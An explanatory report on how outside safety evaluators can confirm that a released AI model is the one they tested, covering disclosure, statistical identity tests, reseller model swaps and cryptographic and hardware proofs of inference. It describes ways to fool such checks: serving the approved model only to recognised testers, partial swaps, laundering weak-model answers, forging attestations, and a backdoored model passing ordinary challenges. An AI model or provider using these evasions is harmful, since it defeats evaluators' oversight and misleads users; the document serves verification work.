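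The preview solved more of these puzzles than the released model, the reverse of what happened with Larch. An evaluator who finds no danger in a stronger model has good reason to think a weaker one is safe in the same respect. But a model that is weaker at puzzles may be stronger at other things. The released o3 could read images, for example, and a test of the text-only preview couldn't have found a danger that depended on images.

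### Drift, carelessness and deceit

A developer can, without meaning to deceive anyone, release a different model from the one tested, as Larch did when it continued routine training. It can label a model carelessly, so that readers attach a score to the wrong version. Or it can deliberately swap one model for another to pass a test or save money.

Suppose three developers each release a model that differs from the tested one in exactly the same way, but each for a different one of these reasons. If an evaluator sends all three models the same prompts, the answers will come from the same probability distributions. More prompts can make the evaluator more certain that the released models differ from the tested ones, but they can't reveal why. In principle, a dishonest provider could also run the approved model only when it recognises a test, and the evaluator might then see no difference.

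Evidence about motive has to come from other sources, such as training logs, internal messages and whether the developer disclosed the difference before anyone asked. The direction of errors across many releases also helps a little. Innocent mistakes should sometimes make a model look worse, so a long run of mistakes that make models look better is suspicious. It isn't proof, because honest staff may check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones.

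There is evidence of both carelessness and deceit in Maverick's case. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta also mentioned the experimental version right beside the score. But according to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but he was also well placed to know. The customisation was clearly deliberate, but it is harder to say whether Meta meant to mislead readers or just didn't mind if they missed the mention of an experimental version.

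### Disclosing differences and retesting

Requiring exactly the same weights and settings would be too strict. A developer that found a flaw in its filters the day before release would have to either release the model with the flaw or restart the outside tests. After release, every small repair would invalidate the evaluator's report. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI systems change constantly, and say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

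One proposal is to attach conditions to each finding. An auditor would state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. Major changes to the model would trigger a new review, while automated monitoring would check for smaller ones. The developer could keep changing its model, provided it disclosed the changes and accepted a retest whenever they could alter the conclusion.

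At present the developer usually decides which changes to a model are material. For its o1 model, OpenAI's *Scope of testing* names a near-final checkpoint and the release of 5 December. OpenAI explains that further training had improved how the model followed formats and instructions, and judges that the earlier frontier tests still applied. Giving this explanation is more useful than giving none, but an evaluator might have disagreed with the judgment, since an AI agent that follows instructions better may also finish long tasks that it used to fail.

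Running a model with more computing power raises the same question even when the weights stay fixed. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticizes OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for the Pro version's, and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could materially affect the risk.

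Developers and evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance which results would call for further investigation. OpenAI set such a threshold on its own for biochemistry, at a rise of 30 percentage points from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points above its predecessor, well below the threshold.

A retest can be small. Suppose Larch's evaluator had picked ten of its 40 break-in tasks at random and run them on the released model. The tested checkpoint completed two of the 40, so it could have completed at most two of the ten. The released model can complete 23 of the 40, so it would have had about a 99% chance of completing three or more, which would have shown that the report was out of date. Retesting a finding about rare behaviour would still take many more runs.

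Developers have already disclosed much of what an evaluator would need, though not all in one place. OpenAI named checkpoints for o1, ARC Prize published its five differences for o3, and METR has a checklist of assurances that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. A full disclosure would cover:

- the exact version and date of every checkpoint that outsiders tested, and of the one released
- any training in between, with its purpose, data and amount
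- any change in the number format of the weights
- the hidden instructions, tools and reasoning budget in the test and in the product
- which filters were on during the test, and what has changed in them since
- which requests go to another model, and what share of traffic that is
- the developer's own scores for the tested and released versions on the same tasks
- which outside findings the developer thinks still hold, and which future changes will trigger a retest

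Some of this would help attackers, especially the details of filters and routing, so the developer might give the full list to the evaluator and a shorter one to the public. Even the full list can be incomplete, because a developer may leave something out by mistake, or would hide the change if it had swapped models on purpose. To catch these omissions, an evaluator has to compare the models themselves, using statistical tests of their answers or cryptographic proof of which weights produced those answers.

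## Statistical tests of which model is answering

If a developer swaps one model for another without disclosing it, an evaluator may be able to detect the swap by running a hypothesis test on the models' answers. The evaluator collects one set of answers from a model whose identity it trusts (the reference) and another from the API it wants to check. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution. The evaluator rejects it if the sets differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

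An evaluator can raise a false alarm, concluding that the model has changed when it hasn't, or miss a real difference. Testers usually limit the probability of a false alarm to 5% or 1% in advance. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, which grows with the number of answers and the size of the difference. A test with 30% power against a certain model swap misses that swap 70% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that the right model is answering.

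### Names, scores and exact matches

Asking the model its name is the easiest check, but the answer is almost worthless as evidence because a provider can put any name it likes in the hidden instructions. A model can also give the wrong name without any intent to deceive, if its developer never trained it to give the right one.

Benchmark scores are harder to fake, but very different models can have similar scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that one reseller seemed to be serving in its place. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen 42.93%. The version used has 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is about 3.5 points, twice the gap, and an evaluator using only GPQA could not have told the two models apart. The gap was larger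 on the competition mathematics of AIME 2025, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen 3.33%.

Most benchmark questions are also public. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can recognise them and send them to the advertised model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one.

Evaluators have to compare distributions of answers instead of single answers, because the same model can produce different text on different systems even when it always chooses its most probable next token. When Cai and colleagues used this setting to check whether the reference and the API produced identical text, the outputs never matched across providers. Small differences in hardware and software can change one token, and everything after it then changes too.

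### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt it is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two independent answers from the reference P, z and z′ are two from the API Q, and k measures how similar two answers are. E means the average over many such pairs. The MMD is the average similarity among P's answers, plus the average similarity among Q's answers, minus twice the average similarity between P's answers and Q's. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

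Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20% of positions on average, and answers from different sources at 17%. The MMD is then 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06.

To run the test, an evaluator:

1. picks a set of prompts, such as 25 opening fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue
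2. collects about ten answers to each prompt from the reference and ten from the API
3. calculates the MMD for each prompt and averages the results
4. shuffles the answers at random between the two sets and recalculates the MMD, many times over
5. rejects the null hypothesis if fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffled sets give an MMD as large as the real one

The shuffling shows how large an MMD chance would produce. With ten answers per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test would probably also have detected Larch's ten days of extra programming training from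 answers unrelated to break-ins.

Statistical power was lower when Gao and colleagues had to compare characters instead of tokens, as is often necessary with commercial APIs. They still caught every swap between unrelated models, but caught swaps within Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time and one mild form of quantisation only 7% of the time.

They ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because they considered either of two number formats legitimate, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from the reference in both formats. Eleven endpoints failed. Some of these were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been, but that doesn't show that the provider had swapped the model, since a wrongly applied sampling setting can also shift the answers a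 long way. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints passed, which the paper discloses.)

The MMD test is much worse at detecting a provider that swaps the model on only some requests. If a share ρ of the answers comes from a substitute, the MMD falls to ρ² times its value for a complete swap. Substituting 20% of the answers therefore leaves only 4% of the signal, and substituting 10% leaves only 1%. Cai and colleagues tested this attack and found that the MMD test did no better than chance at 20% substitution.

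### Token probabilities

Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These log-probabilities carry far more information than the token the model picked. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a one-letter prompt is enough for a test that uses them. The tester sends "x" to each of the two APIs several times, asking for a single token of output and recording the log-probabilities each time. For each token in the lists, the tester averages the log-probability for each API and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences, and random shuffling again shows how large it would be by chance.

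The averaging is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned slightly different values for the same "x" over two weeks. A server processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the rounding in its arithmetic.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models and found that it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. They then monitored 189 public endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed or explained a change, so outsiders don't know how many involved new weights.

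A provider can block this method by withholding the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. With the sampling temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same token every time, but at a tie it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

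Each day they took three samples from each of about five such prompts. When two answers are equally likely, all three samples agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½³) even if nothing has changed, so one prompt's results on one day are weak evidence of a change. They therefore averaged over the prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes also appears in the provider's changelog: Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

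### Honest variation and partial swaps

Most of these tests compare an API with one reference configuration. Honest providers serve the same weights in many configurations, which differ in temperature, hidden instructions and penalties for repeating words. A test that treats each configuration as a different model will wrongly flag honest providers. A better null hypothesis is a composite one, that the answers come from the claimed model in *some* legitimate configuration.

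Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this problem, and for providers that swap the model on only a fraction of requests. The tester runs the claimed model's weights on its own computer and measures how surprising each answer is to that model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score of an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer with z above 3 is very unusual for the claimed model.

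An unfamiliar temperature or penalty shifts the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few answers whose scores stand out from the rest. The tester therefore finds the temperature at which the average score of the batch is about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the tester generates answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit that the count exceeds at most 5% of the time under each one.

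Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from real endpoints. They classed 26 as ordinary and honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short probe, and the test raised false alarms on these at most 6.9% of the time. To simulate swaps, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated themselves from the claimed model. With 200 requests and a 10% swap rate, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The older text-based tests they adapted for comparison, including the MMD test, had no power on the short answers where they ran them.

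The table gives the probability of detection with 200 requests, for answers of up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
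| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most worrying for safety evaluators, who are usually concerned about differences between two versions of one developer's model. Qwen3.6-27B is the release before Qwen3.8-27B, and the test almost never detected it when it came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

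The false-alarm rate also depends on which configurations are listed as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of their list, the rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers.

If one endpoint in ten swaps 10% of its requests, and the test has 69% power and the highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, an endpoint that passes still has a nearly 4% chance of being a swapper. One that fails has about a 53% chance, which is a good reason to investigate it but a poor basis for an accusation.

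### Resellers that serve the wrong model

Zhang and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA looked for model swaps at what they call shadow APIs. These are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in places where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them with eight models each.

Researchers tested 24 resellers' endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. On six test endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substituted models 5% of the time. If those rates hold for the resellers, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be a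 false alarm.

Some of the matches are doubtful, though. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their AIME scores were only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small should have done far worse. Four of the 11 matched a newer or stronger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so cutting costs can't be the whole explanation.

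A correct match didn't guarantee good accuracy either. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the same weights with a smaller reasoning budget.

The study is good evidence that customers sometimes pay for one model and get another. It doesn't establish that the resellers meant to deceive anyone, and it covers only three of the 17 services. It is also very weak evidence about whether developers deceive evaluators. Most of the 17 services were run by individuals who hadn't verifiably identified themselves, and a reseller earns more on every request it sends to a cheaper model. A developer that works with METR or UK AISI has a reputation to protect, and its reasons to cheat, if any,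 are different.

### Providers that recognise the tester

Testers can also choose questions to expose a substitute. In a challenge-and-response protocol, the tester prepares challenges that the provider can't predict, sends them to the API and compares the responses with those of a trusted copy. *Trust from afar* (2026) tested this protocol on GPT-2, a small early language model, and several altered versions of it. Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on the kind of alteration. One responder that switched between models passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored version passed every ordinary set of challenges and failed the first one designed with its trigger in mind, so an evaluator who doesn't know what the trigger might look like can't count on catching such a backdoor.

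Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests to a substitute, and that a certain probe exposes the substitute 30% of the time and never goes off on the right model. Each probe then has a 1.5% chance of catching the provider (0.05 × 0.30). With 100 independent probes, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

and 199 probes would raise it to 95%.

These figures depend heavily on the probe never going off by mistake. If it goes off 1% of the time on the right model, 100 probes of an honest provider will produce at least one false hit 63% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the tester has to require four hits, and the chance of catching the dishonest provider drops from 78% to about 23%.

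If the provider recognises the tester and serves the expected model throughout, the chance of detection is zero even with the perfect probe, however many probes the tester sends. If the provider recognises nine probes in ten, 100 probes catch it only 14% of the time.

A better statistic cannot solve this problem, because while the provider is serving the expected model, its answers have exactly the distribution that the null hypothesis describes. Any test of those answers will therefore flag the provider no more often than it flags an honest one. *Trust from afar* also acknowledges that statistical tests alone cannot rule out switching during an audit.

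Testers can make themselves harder to recognise by buying ordinary accounts, sending prompts that look like other customers' and spreading them over weeks. A provider that wants to cheat must then either risk being caught or serve the right model to anyone who might be a tester. But these precautions work only with a public service. Before release, the evaluator uses credentials that the developer issued for testing, so the developer knows which requests are tests.

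### No reference copy before release

Even when the developer is honest, an evaluator testing an unreleased closed model has no reference to compare it with. Gao and colleagues could compare endpoints with weights that Meta had published, Mei and colleagues could run the claimed model themselves, and Zhang and colleagues had the official APIs. Before release, the developer has the only copies of a closed model, and the model that the public will use may not exist yet.

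The evaluator can still check whether the API stays the same during the test. Daily log-probability checks, costing a few cents a day, would reveal most changes of checkpoint. The evaluator could then confirm when an announced change took effect, or ask the developer about an unannounced one. The checks would not show that the model was the one due for release.

An evaluator can't test whether the public model matches the pre-release one until launch. Gao and colleagues and both of Chauvin's teams allow the reference to be the same API at an earlier time, so the evaluator can save answers from the pre-release model and compare them with the public model's answers. A difference would show that something had changed in between. A match would be evidence that the two models behave alike on those prompts, to the extent that the test had the power to detect a difference.

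These tests work only if the evaluator compares answers produced under the same conditions. The evaluator therefore needs some time before release with the hidden instructions, filters and reasoning budget that customers will get, and with any helpful-only variant.

Stable access matters just as much. Ideally, the pre-release endpoint would stay open for a week or two after launch, so that the evaluator could send each prompt to it and the public endpoint within minutes of each other. If it closes on launch day, the evaluator can compare the public model only with saved answers, and a later change in servers or software could look like a change of model. The public API also has to allow the same measurements. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests stopped working there.

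Ordinary variation in how a model is served can cause false positives. Noise from random sampling mostly averages out with more answers, but systematic differences don't. If the developer runs the test version on a few dedicated machines and the public version on thousands of others, a sensitive test may reject the null hypothesis even when the weights are identical, and collecting more data makes this more likely.

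An evaluator can estimate part of this variation by comparing the pre-release API with itself on different days. It could also ask the developer to run the tested checkpoint on the public servers for an hour, which would show how much the servers alone change the answers. However, the evaluator would have to trust the developer about which checkpoint was running.

Serving faults can also be large. According to Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. An evaluator who compared saved answers with public ones during those weeks could have found a real difference that was not caused by a change in weights.

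A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also flag many changes that don't matter for safety. In Larch's case, an alarm would have been a reason to rerun some of the break-ins, but it could not have replaced the reruns. A statistical test that takes little work is best used to decide when a more laborious retest is worthwhile.

A dishonest developer could also cheat in a before-and-after comparison, because the evaluator has to repeat its old prompts and the developer has them in its logs. Whenever those prompts reappear, even from an anonymous account, the developer could use the tested model to answer them. The evaluator can use new prompts of the same kind, but the test then loses much of its power because it has to compare broader features of the answers, such as their length or how often the model refuses. *Trust from afar* proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each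 response to weights the provider committed to in advance.

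## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model is answering

With evidence tying each answer to particular weights, the evaluator would not need to find a reference model. Before testing starts, the developer publishes a commitment, a short string of digits calculated from the weights. During the test, the developer supplies evidence that the committed weights produced each answer, or each answer in a random sample. The evaluator prints the commitment in its report. After release, users and auditors ask the public service for the same kind of evidence and check it against the same commitment.

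This plan would have exposed Larch's mistake on release day. Ten days of extra training had changed the weights, so the released model could not have produced valid evidence for the old commitment. Nobody would have had to suspect Larch or guess which prompts would reveal the change.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which seemed feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have reason to want such proof, because it would show them if an insider or intruder had tampered with a model in use.

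### Committing to the weights

The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer that has published a hash therefore can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. To stop outsiders from testing guesses about the weights W, the developer can mix in a secret random number r and publish

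c = H(r, W)

where H is the hash function.

Many systems use a tree of hashes instead, called a Merkle tree. The developer cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The developer can later reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the tree by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. For a billion blocks, that takes about 30 hashes.

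A developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another, so the hash alone doesn't show which model is answering. Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and recomputation are three ways to check that the hashed model produced the answers.

### Attestation by secure hardware

When a program starts in a secure enclave, where the operator cannot see it, the chip hashes the program and its data and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in, producing an attestation. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects. To show that individual answers come from that program, the program can create a signing key inside the enclave, have the chip include the public half in the attestation, and sign every answer with the private half.

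The evaluator also has to know what the program does. A program could load the committed weights, ignore them, and forward every question to a different computer, and the attestation would still be valid.

An attestation shows that a particular make of chip reported running a particular program with particular weights. To believe the report, the evaluator has to trust the chip maker. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as timing. Few companies make suitable chips, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

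Attestation takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof because the model runs only once, at near its usual speed. It also works for models of any size that fit on chips that support it.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to safety benchmarks. The benchmark runs on trusted hardware, so the auditor's test data and the developer's model can both stay confidential, and both users and auditors can verify the result. However, according to the paper, everyone then depends on the hardware providers.

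*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially badly. An evaluator who sends questions through an ordinary API shows them to the developer, which could train on them or learn to recognise them. If the questions instead stay encrypted until they reach the enclave, the developer's staff can't read them, and any rule for treating tests differently would have to be inside the attested program.

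Developers have also considered enclaves for everyday use. The security company Irregular and Anthropic published a white paper on running a model service under confidential computing, the industry's name for this kind of protection. The design was meant to protect the weights and users' privacy, but a developer that already served its models this way could probably give evaluators attestations at little extra cost. These are only designs, though, and a trial with an unreleased frontier model would be much stronger evidence that enclaves work for outside testing.

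### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on who made the chip. The developer proves that some weights W match the commitment c, and that running the model F with those weights on the input x gives the output y. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that this is true without learning W.

To build the proof, the developer records every intermediate value of the calculation and shows that the values satisfy the equations that define the model. The verifier doesn't repeat the calculation. It makes random checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why this saves effort. To check a claim that AB = C, a verifier can choose a random vector r and test whether

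A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, calculating AB in the ordinary way takes about 512 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 192 million. When all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Full proof systems apply related checks to the whole model. They derive the random choices by hashing the developer's commitments, so the developer can't pick choices that would let a wrong result pass, and they add random masks to hide the weights.

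Until late 2026, such proofs were too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) estimated in February that the best ones took thousands of times longer than ordinary inference. Other work that year tried to reduce this overhead by restructuring the proofs. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves each layer of the model separately and links the proofs through commitments. The proofs total about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model.

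Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a much faster system, on 2 November. Researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and other organisations built it and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters (individual weights) but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

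With FlashProve, the developer first spends about 39 minutes calculating a commitment to the weights. After the model has answered some requests, the system proves a batch of them together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests on one Nvidia H100 chip, but only 17 for a single request. Proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each therefore takes just under four minutes, and proving one alone takes about a minute.

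Each FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Overall, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper about a competing system, lists several limits of FlashProve:

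- By default, a proof covers one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to follow a window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard.
- The window holds at most 1,024 tokens.
- FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the developer cuts a reply short, the remainder passes as a shorter reply.
- One commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests.

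The last limit means that a popular service could use up a commitment quickly, and evaluators would then need proof that the next one contained the same weights. The limit on window length is more serious. UK AISI's cyber tests can take tens of millions of tokens, and the model needs far more than 1,024 of them in its context window at once. FlashProve can confirm which model answered a short biology question, but it can't yet do so for these cyber tests.

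FlashProve's designers wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, but Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code may not match exactly. The prover is not formally verified. A bug in it couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, which would worry a developer more. Сизов (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

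Solberg's own system, Sable, proves more about smaller models. A proof covers every token of a reply, the rule for when to stop, and random sampling from a seed that the verifier can check. On one GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents to prove at public GPU prices. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system as built suits open-weight models.

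In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also aim to prove every generated token. The start-up Attestable has advertised 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* found that outsiders could not rerun the benchmark as of 12 August.

### Proving a random sample of answers

An evaluator doesn't need a proof for every answer. The developer can log its answers as it gives them and publish a hash of the log. The evaluator can then pick answers at random, and the developer must prove that the committed model produced them. The evaluator has to pick after the developer publishes the hash, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could run the committed model for those requests only.

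Suppose a developer uses another model to answer 5% of requests, and those answers never have valid proofs. Checking 59 answers then gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). FlashProve could prove 59 short requests in three batches in about 11 minutes on one H100. The statistical probe described earlier needed 199 attempts for the same result.

Substituted answers can have valid proofs in FlashProve's default setting, so the assumption that they never do is too strong. If a smaller model happens to choose the same next token as the committed model, the developer can prove that token honestly. The evaluator should therefore check tokens that are hard to predict, or check whole replies.

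*Trust from afar* proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response. The proof ensures that the response is consistent with the committed model, even if the provider knows it is being audited. The evaluator can then use challenge questions to study how the model behaves, including whether it has a backdoor, rather than to check which model is answering.

### Recomputing the answers

A trusted party with a copy of the weights can check whether an answer came from that model by running the model again. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) made this practical by having the provider save a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. The provider selects the largest activations and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set in one small Llama model. The checker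 then runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and tests whether the activations match closely enough.

Checking is faster than answering because the checker already has the full text and can process all its tokens at once, while the provider had to produce them one by one. Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or number format in their experiments, with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

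Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used it when training a 32-billion-parameter model with text generated on computers that the organisers didn't control (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). The checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The organisers could also check a random sample of the batches, and contributors had a reason to be honest in every batch because they were paid for valid work and penalised for invalid work.

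A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A cheating provider could let a weak model write the answer, then run the strong one over the finished text to get a genuine fingerprint. Song calls this "laundering". In a dangerous-capability test, it would let a developer present a weak model's failures as a strong model's. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked whether the model would plausibly have sampled those tokens. Other methods, including DiFR from 2025, can use the provider's random seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each step.

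In INTELLECT-2, the organisers had the weights and checked the work of strangers who were running them. Before a release, the developer has the only copy of the weights and is also the party being examined. Song argues that neither fingerprints nor repeated runs help a customer of a closed model, who has no access to the weights, the hidden text or the seed. An evaluator is in a better position if the developer lets the evaluator's staff run the checking software on a separate machine inside the company. The staff would first hash that machine's copy of the weights to check that it matches the commitment.

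In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) look for a method between a full cryptographic proof, which takes too much computation, and rerunning the model, which customers can't do when the model is large.

The table compares the main options.

| Method | What the evidence shows | Whom the evaluator must trust | Cost | Largest model |
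|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A chip reported running this program with these weights | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access to the chip | Near that of ordinary serving | No built-in limit |
| FlashProve | The committed weights favour this token after this text | The verifying software and its cryptography | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of serving | 400 billion parameters |
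| Sable | The committed weights produced this whole reply | The same; the developer must also trust the evaluator | 41 to 50 times the time of running the model | 32 billion |
| TOPLOC | The weights processed this text, within a tolerance | Whoever has the weights and does the checking | Checking takes as little as a hundredth of the time of generation | 32 billion |

### If the developer owns the hardware

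Chip makers sell enclaves largely to customers who rent other people's computers and want protection from the operator. In a pre-release test, the operator is the developer, which can keep the machine in its own building indefinitely. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, as noze notes. Researchers have also broken enclaves by tampering with their memory. In the BadRAM attack, which *Attestable Audits* cites, altered memory modules give the processor false information about where its data is stored.

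A developer that extracted a chip's signing key could sign attestations for calculations that never took place, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish them from real ones. This would take skill and a willingness to commit fraud, so attestation is still good protection against carelessness and casual cheating. An evaluator worried about fraud could ask for the chips to be housed in a neutral company's data centre. It could also require zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the attested answers, because forging an attestation wouldn't help the developer produce those proofs.

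Tampering with a chip doesn't defeat a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier checks the mathematics and doesn't rely on the hardware. Song notes that the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which processor did the work or when. This hardly matters to an evaluator, since the answer is still the one the committed model would have given.

### Filters and hidden instructions

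In a blog post on verifiable inference, Kind distinguishes four guarantees, and a proof about a model's weights directly supports only the guarantee that the requested model ran. The other three are that the model received the input the user sent, that it ran with the requested settings, and that the user received the output it generated.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable disclosed that the service would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it for frontier language-model development. A provider could do this by adding a hidden instruction, which would leave the weights unchanged, so a proof covering only the weights would still be valid for the degraded answer. An evaluator measuring Fable's research ability could have had perfect evidence that Fable was answering and still got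 a score that was far too low.

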